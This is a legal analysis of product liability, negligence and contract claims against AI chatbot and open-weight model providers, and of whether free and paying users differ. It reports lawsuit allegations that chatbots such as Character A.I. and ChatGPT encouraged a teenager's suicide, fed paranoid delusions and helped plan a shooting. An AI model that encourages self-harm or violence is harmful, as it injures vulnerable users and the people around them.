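The closest published analogy to a free model download is probably the design files for the "Liberator", a plastic pistol. Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit founded by Cody Wilson, posted the files on its website in May 2013. Anyone with a 3D printer could make the parts, add a nail from a hardware shop as the firing pin, and assemble a working gun. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then sent a letter suggesting that Defense Distributed might have broken export rules, and the organisation took the files down, but copies were already on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay.

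In August 2018 a federal court barred Defense Distributed from posting the files online but allowed it to mail them within the United States. Defense Distributed then began selling them on USB drives at a suggested price of $10. Some Liberators work, but others explode, and in a test filmed by a Dallas television station, pieces of the barrel flew twenty-five yards.

Mannion, then a law student, asked whether someone injured by a Liberator could bring a product liability claim under the third Restatement. Mannion thinks the organisation was plainly in the business of selling when it charged for the files, because it promoted the gun to a large following on Twitter and YouTube and took orders through an ordinary checkout page. That seems right, if a design file is a product at all.

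Strict liability is harder to establish for the free downloads. Mannion cites a note in which the Restatement's reporters, the scholars who drafted it, accept that a commercial entity can be strictly liable for products it gives away. But the companies in the decided cases expected some commercial benefit from the gift, and Mannion accepts that Defense Distributed had no commercial motive in 2013, when Wilson talked about "creating the new order in the crumbling shell of the old order". Mannion therefore turns to another note, in which the reporters observe that courts stretched the word "sell" to cover new situations and often consider public policy when they do. Mannion argues that turning away many injured people only because they had paid nothing would be bad policy, and so it is "possible" that courts would treat the organisation as a distributor.

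Mannion's argument isn't very convincing. Section 20 requires a commercial transaction, and a free download hardly looks like one. Mannion concedes in a footnote that this is the main difficulty, but treats it as a conflict between the section and the reporters' note. The note describes how courts came to cover leases and samples, which does not remove a requirement from the rule. The policy argument also goes too far, because it would apply equally to the friend who received the hobbyist's gift, and under the Restatement that friend must prove negligence.

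A claimant would do better to argue that Defense Distributed had a commercial purpose in 2013. It described itself as a firm that made "products and services", and five years later it was selling the same files. If it hoped in 2013 that free files would bring in paying customers, the reasoning in McKisson's case would apply. The 2018 sales are weak evidence of that hope, since they began only after a court had restricted free distribution. A claimant who got the files from The Pirate Bay would face a further problem, because it is not obvious that Defense Distributed "provided" anything to that person. Mannion does not discuss this problem.

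Even if the design was shared for a commercial purpose, a claimant would have to show that the design was at fault and not the printing. After the Dallas test, viewers blamed the tester for using the wrong plastic. The developer of an open-weight model could similarly blame how someone had set up or retrained a downloaded copy.

### Four suppliers of a free model

If a court accepts a model as a product, a large company's free chatbot would probably fall within section 20. If the company hopes that free users will become subscribers, the free tier resembles the lotion sample. If it earns money from advertisements, it is supplying the chatbot to promote "some other commercial activity". The company never hands over a copy of the model, but Towmotor also kept ownership of its forklift. Arguing that the chatbot is free would therefore not help the company much. Its best defence is that it provides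 a service, and its case depends on whether the court agrees.

A chatbot on an airline's website, like the one that misinformed Jake Moffatt, is closer to the shopping cart, because the airline provides it as a convenience to people buying something else. The airline could escape strict liability on that ground, even though the tribunal readily found that it owed Moffatt a duty of care in negligence. But the casino's glass was also incidental to its business, and the court let that claim proceed.

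When a company releases a model's weights for free and also sells hosted access to the same model, the question is whether the free release promotes the paid business. Announcements that advertise both together, or a download page that links to the paid API, would be good evidence that it does. The hope of future sales was enough in McKisson's case. Under California's recreational use statute, however, courts do not count a remote, potential benefit as payment. A developer would prefer the California approach, but section 20 refers to promotion, not payment, so its wording favours the injured user.

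That reasoning works best for unaltered copies. Section 402A covers only products that reach the user "without substantial change". If someone downloads the weights, undoes the safety training with further training and passes the model on, the developer has a strong argument that the dangerous version is not the one it released. For altered copies, the outcome may depend more on the alteration than on what the developer earned.

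A university that publishes a model for other researchers is in a better position, because it may have no commercial transaction for section 20 to cover. Being a non-profit is not enough on its own, since Mannion's analysis of the paid Liberator files treats a non-profit as an ordinary seller. But judges have been reluctant to extend commercial rules to charitable work. In a 1965 case that Steenson describes, a patient sued a Minneapolis blood bank after contracting hepatitis from a transfusion. Minnesota's highest court refused to imply a warranty, partly because giving blood was "a voluntary and charitable activity". The university could lose this advantage if it charged companies for a licence or released the model to attract customers for a spin-off business.

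The university might also call its model experimental and rely on Gaston's case, but that comparison is weaker. Chymopapain went only to selected doctors, who had to monitor the results closely, and Gaston had agreed to an investigational treatment. A line on a public download page that says "for research use" does little to inform the people who eventually talk to the model.

Strict liability for a lone developer who trains a small model at weekends and posts it online depends on whether the developer is in the business of distributing models. Usually the developer won't be. Selling a copy or two to acquaintances would not change that, just as selling one car doesn't make someone a dealer, but regular sales would. A million downloads would count towards being in business, but probably wouldn't be enough without advertising, contracts or income.

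Even then, an injured person may have someone else to sue. Strict liability reaches distributors as well as manufacturers, and the defendant in McKisson's case was the lotion's distributor. A company that sells a homework app built on the weekend developer's model is in business even though the developer is not, so it could be strictly liable for a defect in the model that it had no part in creating.

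## Is a hosted model a product or a service, and has price mattered in the chatbot lawsuits?

A company that offers a free chatbot can argue that the chatbot is a service, not a product, which is a better defence to strict product liability than the lack of a price. AI companies now face dozens of lawsuits over suicides, killings and delusions in which the service defence could matter. Some of the users had subscriptions, and some of the people who died had never used the chatbot, so the suits also give some indication of how judges and lawyers view payment.

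### What depends on the label

Courts apply strict liability to products and negligence to services. Someone injured by a plumber's bad repair therefore has to prove carelessness, unlike someone injured by a faulty new boiler.

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an article about California law, traces the legal difference between products and services to problems of proof. Someone hurt by a mass-produced object would struggle to find the careless act in a long production process, and often had no contract with the manufacturer. A service provider usually deals with the customer directly and tailors the work to their needs, so it is easier to find out what went wrong.

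Whether a hosted model counts as a product or a service matters less than it once did for claims about design, because strict liability for design has moved closer to negligence. The distinction matters more in California, where families have filed many of the chatbot suits. A claimant there can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, according to SCOCAblog.

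Whether a hosted model is a product or a service also affects how far a company can limit its liability by contract. A business that provides a service can sometimes limit its liability for negligence in its terms, but a seller of new products generally can't use a contract to avoid strict liability when a defect injures a consumer.

Section 19 of the third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Services do not count, even commercial ones. A chatbot isn't tangible, so a claimant has to argue that it is distributed and used like something tangible. The electricity example helps the claimant because electricity, like a hosted model, reaches customers from equipment that the supplier keeps.

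Older cases favor the companies. According to *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026), courts for decades treated software as a service and handled complaints about it mainly through the user agreement. Courts have also refused to treat ideas and information as products. They rejected product claims over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab someone, and over the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books. Product liability therefore covers a games console that catches fire, but not the ideas a player takes from a game's story. Since a chatbot produces mostly words, this distinction could put much of what it does beyond strict liability.

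### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, downloaded Character A.I., an app in which users talk to chatbots that play characters. The app was free, with a premium version for $9.99 a month, and was rated suitable for children 12 and over.

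Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. He upgraded to the premium version, which gave him exclusive content and faster replies. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with one of the characters, and killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

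The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and had not been directed at Garcia herself. The claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death went forward.

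In one defence, the defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, as it protects video games and other media. Conway replied that they hadn't explained how the output resembled those media. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to a language model. At that point in the case, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech.

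The defendants also argued that the app was a service. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The judge in that case had treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned a defect in the app, not the information it displayed. Conway made the same distinction among Garcia's complaints, treating sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content, and the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the inability to block indecent material and the characters' human mannerisms as design. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

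This distinction is hard to apply to a language model. Conway classed human mannerisms such as stuttering and saying "Uhm" as design, but these are words on a screen. A model's manner of speaking and its response to a suicidal teenager both come largely from its training and instructions. Garcia could therefore argue that failing to train a model to steer such a user towards help is also a design defect. If courts accept that, the exception for ideas will cover very little. If they reject it, a missing age check could lead to strict liability while poor safety training could not, which would be odd, since safety training prevents much of the harm.

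*USA Trends and Developments* (2026), by the lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, describes a practical advantage for claimants, who can challenge particular features without first establishing that software in general is a product. A company may then have to disclose its design decisions and internal safety tests, even if it eventually wins.

The ruling on Google is relevant to developers whose models other companies use. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that Conway let the case proceed against Google as the maker of a component, because Google had allegedly contributed technology to the app and substantially participated in integrating it. The theory did not require Sewell to have bought anything from Google. A developer that publishes weights and has no contact with the companies that download them would have a better defence than Google, since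 it takes no part in the integration and doesn't choose those companies' age checks or reporting tools.

### Where Sewell's subscription counted

Character Technologies argued that it owed Sewell no duty of care because it had no special relationship with him. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control of an app like custody of a patient. But under Florida law a duty also arises when someone creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. Conway found that the defendants had allegedly created such a risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public". The release came before Sewell subscribed, and the same reasoning would apply to a child who never subscribed.

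In the discussion of whether the app was a product, the closest point about money comes from a quoted, unadopted recommendation in a case about the dating app Grindr. The recommendation's reasons for treating Grindr as a product include the company's revenue and profits from the app. That reason would apply equally to an app that earns all its money from advertising.

The fee mattered only to the unjust enrichment claim, which seeks to recover a benefit that it would be unfair for the other side to keep. Character Technologies replied that Sewell had received the premium features in return for his money. Judge Conway noted that the company had allegedly received both monthly fees and large amounts of Sewell's personal data, and she wasn't prepared to say that access to the app was adequate compensation for the data. A free user could therefore make much of the same argument. A successful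 claim would return the benefit but wouldn't compensate the family for Sewell's death.

McWaters and Stubblefield record that in July 2025 Conway refused permission for an early appeal. The parties later settled before the court reached the merits, according to an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeal court considered whether it was a product. The Mondaq article describes the product question as still open, whereas McWaters and Stubblefield write as though Conway had settled it for this app. The more cautious reading seems right, because her ruling is persuasive but other courts don't have to follow it.

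### Social media: free apps before a jury

If payment were important to liability, that should have shown in the lawsuits over social media addiction, since Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube are free to use and earn most of their money from advertising. SCOCAblog cites an estimate that these platforms made $11 billion from advertising to American minors in 2022.

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the claimants alleged that features of social media apps had addicted young users and caused depression, self-harm and eating disorders. The California trial court rejected their product liability claims, reasoning that social media platforms are not tangible and that people use them in such different ways that the usual tests for a defective design don't work. The judge considered negligence law flexible enough to deal with the new technology. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent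 in the design of their platforms.

This verdict is the best evidence in these cases that a free user can win without the model being classed as a product. It is one jury's decision on one set of facts, and other courts need not follow it. But it suggests that whether the model is a product is less decisive than either side tends to claim, at least where the claimant has good evidence of what the company knew.

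Other judges have been more willing to apply the product label. The federal court in California that handles many similar cases looked at each feature separately, declining to decide whether a whole platform was a product, and held that some features were similar enough to physical property to count as products. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case about minors who died after buying fentanyl from other Snapchat users, a state judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. California courts have also disagreed about whether Facebook and the Uber app are products.

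None of the reasons SCOCAblog reports on either side concerns price. The judges asked whether the thing was tangible, whether people used it in uniform ways, and whether the complaint was about features or content. SCOCAblog itself argues that a platform is a mass-produced item like a hammer, because every user gets the same design even if they see different posts.

That argument carries over to chatbots fairly well, since everyone uses the same weights. But a chatbot writes a new reply for each person, which makes it more like a personal service than a feed of other people's videos is. SCOCAblog's further claim that platforms have no direct relationship with their users is doubtful, because users open an account and accept the company's terms. The better argument for claimants is that this relationship gives users no more insight into how the system works than a driver has into the design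 of a car.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. He began paying a monthly fee in January 2025, according to the website of their law firm, Edelson. He died by suicide that April, aged 16. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

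The original complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes strict product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, then repeats both as negligence claims. Lawyers often plead both ways, and doing so means the family wouldn't lose the whole case if a court decided that ChatGPT was a service.

In November 2025, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Asianet Newsable. The company also relied on its terms of use, including a clause limiting its liability. According to PC Gamer, it argued too that Adam had misused the product, because its policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. None of these defences depends on whether Adam paid, since OpenAI's terms apply to free users too.

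In February 2026 the California courts grouped the Raine case with others in San Francisco Superior Court under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The order put similar cases before one judge but didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield read too much into the title when they take it as a sign that courts are willing to embrace product liability claims against AI companies.

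*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, reports that the lawyers' request for coordination described eight of the twelve cases. Five of the eight concerned deaths. The people who died were aged 16 to 48, and two were minors.

The number of cases has grown quickly. At a hearing in July 2026, the claimants' lawyers expected the total to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Claimants filed thirteen more suits on 13 and 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

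One of the private suits in October was over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that helped bring the case, describes two other claimants who say that months of conversation with the chatbot left them psychotic. All three suits claim both product liability and negligence.

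Another family has described ChatGPT in terms that make it sound more like a service. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman died after the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Her parents allege that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. If a court accepted the comparison to a doctor, it might apply the higher standard of care that doctors must meet, but doctors owe that standard to their patients whether or not they are paid.

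No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. According to Mondaq, the judge in the Raine case had not resolved duty, defect or causation. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The San Francisco judge could follow the social media ruling that rejected the product label, or the approach in the Snapchat case. Trial courts in California don't bind one another, so a firm answer will probably have to come from an appeal court or the legislature.

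### What the lawyers did with the fee

Several users whose cases have attracted attention were subscribers, including Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who both had ChatGPT Plus. Brooks's complaint (Tech Justice Law, 2025) mentions his subscription when describing which OpenAI company managed it, as does Irwin's, also by Tech Justice Law.

| Case | Had the user paid? | Did the payment affect the argument? |
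|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Yes, after starting on the free version | Only in the claim for unjust enrichment, alongside personal data |
| K.G.M. v. Meta | No, the apps were free | Not in the judge's reported reasons, which concerned what a platform is and how people use it |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Yes, monthly | Not in OpenAI's reported defences |
| Brooks v. OpenAI and Irwin v. OpenAI | Yes, ChatGPT Plus | Used to describe the role of one of the OpenAI companies |

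The suits against OpenAI are an imperfect test of whether price matters. The free plan limits messages, so people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day are more likely to subscribe, and subscribers are probably overrepresented among the people who sue. OpenAI also has no opportunity to argue that it owes less to free users when the user was paying. The social media verdict is better evidence because that case involved no subscription.

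Payment could still matter under California's test of what an ordinary consumer expects. Someone who pays $200 a month for a model might reasonably expect more accurate legal research than someone on a free plan. But it is much harder to believe that people expect a free chatbot to encourage a suicidal teenager, so paying and free users probably have the same expectations about the kinds of injuries in these lawsuits.

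The fee is more useful to the Raines in their claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, because private claimants under that statute must have lost money or property, such as the price of a subscription. That requirement affects who can bring the claim but has no bearing on how much care OpenAI owed Adam.

### People who never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their Connecticut home. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court over his suicide.

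In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused a request by OpenAI and its co-defendants to put the second case on hold. He found substantial doubt that the state case would resolve every issue, since one case concerns the mother's death and the other the son's, according to Daily Journal (2026). Both estates claim strict liability and negligence. If the duty of care came from a subscription, the mother's claim would depend on whether her son had bought one, which seems arbitrary. Justice Shanahan made the same objection in the Nebraska campsite case.

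People who weren't users face a different obstacle, because negligence law usually doesn't require anyone to control another adult or warn others about them unless there is a special relationship. The best-known American exception comes from Tarasoff (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Nobody knows yet whether a chatbot company is enough like a therapist for that exception to apply.

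OpenAI relies on this obstacle in the case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people and injured others. The widow of one of the men killed sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack, and a wounded bystander filed another suit in July. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the widow's case, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The widow has also responded to a free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

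The suit mentions both the free version of ChatGPT and sales of ChatGPT Plus, but only to show that OpenAI does enough business in Florida for a court there to hear the case. The widow's best argument on duty may be the one that succeeded in Garcia's case. If releasing a chatbot creates a foreseeable risk to others, the duty need not be limited to its users. She might also benefit if ChatGPT counts as a product, because Florida's highest court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted. A bystander to a shooting would still have to show that a defect in ChatGPT caused the injury, even though a person decided to fire the gun.

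The company's knowledge is likely to matter more than the user's subscription plan. The families of people killed or injured in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI failed to contact the authorities even though the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). In their seven suits, they also allege that ChatGPT is a defective product that did not challenge the shooter or direct her to help.

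A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI had an even more direct warning. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says that a ChatGPT user was stalking her and that she reported him to the company, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. If that is true, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the danger was unforeseeable.

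A company can act on such warnings only if it hosts the model. OpenAI can read flagged conversations and close an account, whether or not the user pays. The developer of an open-weight model never sees what people do with their downloaded copies, so a duty to report dangerous users would make little sense for that developer. A subscription might still matter in practice, because billing details make a dangerous user easier to identify to the police. Reasonable care could then require a company to do more about a subscriber than about someone it cannot identify, but the extra step would protect the potential victim, who may never have paid for anything.

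## What can a paying user claim that a free user cannot?

In June 2026, users of Claude Max filed a proposed class action against Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* (Konnath, 2026), Anthropic markets the plans as giving five or 20 times the usage of its cheaper subscriptions, but the users allege that they get far less. Their complaint is that they did not get what they paid for, not that they were injured or that Anthropic trained its model carelessly. A free user could hardly make the same complaint.

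Contract law and some consumer statutes depend on a bargain, but tort law doesn't, so the fee mattered little in the lawsuits over suicides and killings.

### Free users have contracts too

A free user of a chatbot usually has a contract with the provider. People accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using ChatGPT, whether or not they pay. Anthropic likewise has one set of consumer terms for Claude Free, Pro and Max.

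American courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gave consideration for it. Hillman (2010), *Contract Law in Context*, explains that a condition attached to a gift is not consideration if it is simply what the recipient must do to receive the gift, but anything beyond that usually is. If you offer a neighbour your old ladder on condition that they collect it, you have promised a gift, but if they must also mow your lawn, you have made a contract. A free user who lets a company develop its models with their conversations has arguably given consideration, because this goes beyond what they must do to receive the service.

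Free downloads are harder to classify. Hillman thinks an open-source licence is supported by consideration if it obliges people to share modified versions on the same terms. The Free Software Foundation long maintained that such licences were only copyright permissions. Hillman and O'Rourke, in *Rethinking Consideration in the Electronic Age*, examine whether contract law suits free software. A licence that requires almost nothing of the person downloading the model is the most likely to be a mere permission.

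A free user's contract is of limited use because the company promises so little. OpenAI promises all users 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm them. Subscribers also get notice of price rises, and a refund for prepaid, unused time if OpenAI discontinues the service. Both free users and subscribers agree to settle disputes by arbitration, with no jury and no class action, unless they opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account.

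A free user's contract can still support a lawsuit. In 2014, a federal appeals court revived contract and fraud claims by Facebook users who said the company had passed their personal information to advertisers. The users had paid nothing, but the court accepted that losing the sales value of their information could count as damage.

### Warranties that come with a sale

The implied warranty on goods that a merchant sells comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. The Code defines a sale as the passing of title for a price. The price need not be money, so a swap counts as a sale, but a gift does not.

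A chatbot subscription involves a merchant and a price, but probably not a sale of goods. The Code defines goods as movable things, and a subscriber gets a month's access to a model, not a copy of it. US courts have often treated software as goods when the customer received a copy, so model weights sold for a fee might qualify. But developers usually release downloadable models for free.

A subscriber who overcame these obstacles would then face the provider's warranty disclaimer. The Code generally lets a merchant exclude the warranty by selling something "as is", and OpenAI and Anthropic both use those words. A few states, including Massachusetts, restrict such exclusions for consumer goods. The federal Magnuson-Moss Act also lets consumers sue over breaches of implied warranties, and FindLaw's *Performance Warranties in Computer Contracts* argues that it covers software sold in shops or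 distributed to individuals over the internet. But the Act defines consumer products as tangible personal property, and a hosted model fits that definition poorly.

The American Law Institute's 2009 software principles proposed a stronger warranty. They cover contracts for access to software over a network, so a court could apply them to a hosted chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot counts as goods. Under section 3.05(b), anyone who transfers software for money, or for a right to money, promises that it "contains no material hidden defects" that they knew of at the time.

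The supplier cannot disclaim this warranty. Hillman explains that "as is" should protect a supplier against faults it did not know about, but not against ones it knew about and concealed. According to *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, an article by the drafters, the defect must be serious enough to be a material breach of the contract, and one that the user would not find through any testing they did or should have done. A supplier can avoid liability by disclosing the defect clearly enough for a reasonable user to understand its nature.

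Suppose a company's tests show that its model silently skips every tenth page when it summarises long contracts. The company sells subscriptions for that purpose anyway, with only a general warning that answers may be inaccurate. A subscriber could argue that the warning did not disclose this defect. A free user could not rely on the section, because the company received no money in return for the software. An app funded by advertising is a less clear case, because the company receives money from advertisers rather than users.

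Section 3.05(b) is the closest thing in American software law to a payment-based rule, but it requires honesty rather than care. If the company in the example had never tested its model on long documents, it would not have breached the warranty, although it might have been negligent. It is unclear how "at the time of the transfer" applies to a subscription that renews every month while the company keeps updating the model.

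Microsoft and the Linux Foundation jointly opposed section 3.05(b) before the Institute approved it, arguing that it would lead to more lawsuits. Hillman replied that companies could often comply by posting a list of known defects online. The drafters say the section only restates existing rules on good faith and fraudulent concealment. If that is right, a company that deliberately conceals a dangerous fault from free users may still be liable to them for fraud. The section becomes law only where a court adopts it.

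### Consumer statutes in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whether or not the user pays. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced it against makers of free apps. In 2013, for example, it settled with the maker of a free flashlight app that had shared users' locations with advertisers without properly telling them. Federal rules also require advertisers to conspicuously state any conditions attached to a free offer, according to a FindLaw article on open-source licensing.

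Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so neither free users nor subscribers can sue under it. People who want compensation have to rely on state law, and some state statutes require a purchase. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services "by purchase or lease", and the main consumer statute in Texas uses the same phrase.

In 2011, the trial judge rejected the Facebook users' claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act because they had not bought anything, and did not accept that handing over personal information counted as payment. The judge also dismissed their claim under the Unfair Competition Law because they had not lost money or property, and the appeal court later upheld that dismissal.

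Other judges have since been more sympathetic. In a 2021 case about Google's free Chrome browser, a federal judge in California held that users who lost control of their personal information had lost money or property. If that view prevails, many free users of chatbots could sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The Keyword reports that OpenAI, under a privacy policy updated in April 2026, turns on marketing cookies by default for free ChatGPT users in the United States. But this theory lets users recover only for the lost information, so it would not help someone who complains that the chatbot gave a wrong answer.

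A user can sometimes count as a consumer even if someone else paid. In 1985, the Supreme Court of Texas held that an employee was a consumer of the insurance that his employer had bought for its staff. On that reasoning, an employee who uses ChatGPT Enterprise at work could also count as a consumer.

### The UK and EU rules

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and the trader cannot exclude these requirements. The consumer does not have to prove that the trader was careless. The same rights cover free content that comes with something the consumer paid for, but only if people cannot generally get it without paying, so they do not cover a free chatbot that anyone can open.

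Under section 46 of the Act, a trader who supplies digital content under a contract must repair or pay for damage to the consumer's device or other digital content if reasonable care and skill would have prevented it. The consumer need not have paid for the content. If a free AI agent carelessly deletes a user's family photographs, the user can rely on section 46, provided there was a contract. A subscriber would have the same claim, and could also complain that the agent was of unsatisfactory quality without having to show carelessness.

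It is unsettled whether a chatbot supplies digital content or a service under the Act. If it supplies a service, the trader must use reasonable care and skill under any consumer contract, whether or not the consumer pays. A British free user therefore has a statutory right to reasonable care in at least some circumstances, but only paying users get the guarantee of quality.

EU Directive 2019/770, which member states have applied through national laws since January 2022, also protects some free users. It covers digital content and services for which a consumer either pays a price or supplies personal data. Supplying data does not count if the trader uses it only to provide the service or comply with the law. The directive would normally cover a company that trains its models on free users' conversations or uses their data to choose advertisements.

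Under the directive, the service must match the contract and perform as consumers can reasonably expect of that kind of service. A trader can't avoid this standard with a blanket "as is" clause. To provide less, it must tell the consumer specifically which feature falls short, and the consumer must accept that expressly and separately.

Payment still affects the remedies. A dissatisfied free user can ask the provider to fix the service and, if that fails, end the contract. A subscriber can also get a price reduction or a refund but, unlike a free user, cannot end the contract over a minor fault. Each member state's law governs compensation for any further harm.

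A free user might lose the directive's protection by opting out of training and personalised advertising, if the provider then uses the data only to run the service. The same could happen under a rule based on monetisation. The directive also excludes free open-source software unless the supplier uses personal data for more than improving that software's security, compatibility or interoperability. So someone who downloads an open-weight model under a free open-source licence and runs it at home normally has no claim against the developer under the directive.

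### How much the terms let a user recover

Outside Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic both limit what an individual user can recover, and the limit depends partly on fees. OpenAI caps its total liability under its terms at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) sets the cap at $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater.

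A ChatGPT subscriber who has paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $240, and a free user $100. Under Anthropic's terms, the same price would produce a cap of $120. The comparison at other prices is:

| Monthly price, paid for at least a year | Most the user could recover from OpenAI | Most the user could recover from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $100 |
| $8 | $100 | $100 |
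| $20 | $240 | $120 |
| $200 | $2,400 | $1,200 |

Someone who pays $8 a month has the same liability cap as a free user, because a year of payments comes to $96, which is below the $100 minimum. A new subscriber at $20 a month also has the same cap until their payments exceed $100, which takes more than five months.

These are maximum amounts, and the user must still prove a claim. If the misinformed bakery owner's tax penalty came to $1,500, the cap would leave even a $20-a-month subscriber $1,260 short. OpenAI also excludes indirect and consequential losses, and might argue that the penalty is one. Anthropic's exclusion is broader because it also covers direct damages, with the cap as a fallback.

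For a subscriber, the liability cap works much like a refund of recent fees, which is a benefit of paying but not a higher standard of care.

Business customers pay more than consumers and get somewhat more contractual protection. In its business agreement of May 2025, OpenAI promises that its services will conform in all material respects to their documentation, a promise missing from its consumer terms. The business agreement caps liability at 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record from an archive of companies' terms, shows the same exceptions in the version dated January 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) disclaim all warranties for beta services.

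Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* draw the sharpest distinction based on payment. If someone sues a customer for copyright infringement over Claude's output, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment, but only if the claim concerns the customer's "paid use" of the service. The terms generally cap liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with no minimum. Read literally, this means a start-up that has used only promotional credits could recover nothing, while an individual on Claude's free plan could recover up to $100.

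### Where the terms stop working

Both companies apply their limits only as far as the law allows. That qualification matters most when someone is injured or killed.

California law governs OpenAI's consumer terms. Under section 1668 of the state's Civil Code, a contract cannot exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. In a 2025 dispute between a barbecue sauce company and its manufacturer, California's highest court applied the section to clauses that only limit damages. A damages cap of $100 or $240 would therefore not protect a provider that wilfully injured a user.

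Claims for carelessness are less straightforward. California courts often enforce agreements that release gyms and sports organisers from liability for ordinary negligence, but generally not for gross negligence. The leading case, from 2007, concerned a disabled 14-year-old who drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a release.

For some important services, courts will not enforce even a release from liability for ordinary negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the court refused to enforce a release that a Los Angeles hospital run by the University of California had required a patient to sign before admission. The court saw no difference between the care a hospital owes to paying and nonpaying patients. One factor it listed was whether a customer could pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers individual users that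 option in its consumer terms.

A court would have to decide whether a chatbot is more like a hospital or a gym. Someone who uses it to write limericks has a weak argument under *Tunkl*, while someone who relies on it for medical advice has a better one, especially if the company promotes it for that purpose. Paying for a subscription adds little, if anything, to either argument.

The Uniform Commercial Code would also help if a court classed the chatbot as consumer goods, because it presumes that a clause limiting compensation for personal injury from such goods is unconscionable (too unfair to enforce). In the UK, a trader cannot use a contract or notice to limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, whether or not the consumer paid. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's European terms include the same liability cap as its American ones, but in an addendum for business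 users.

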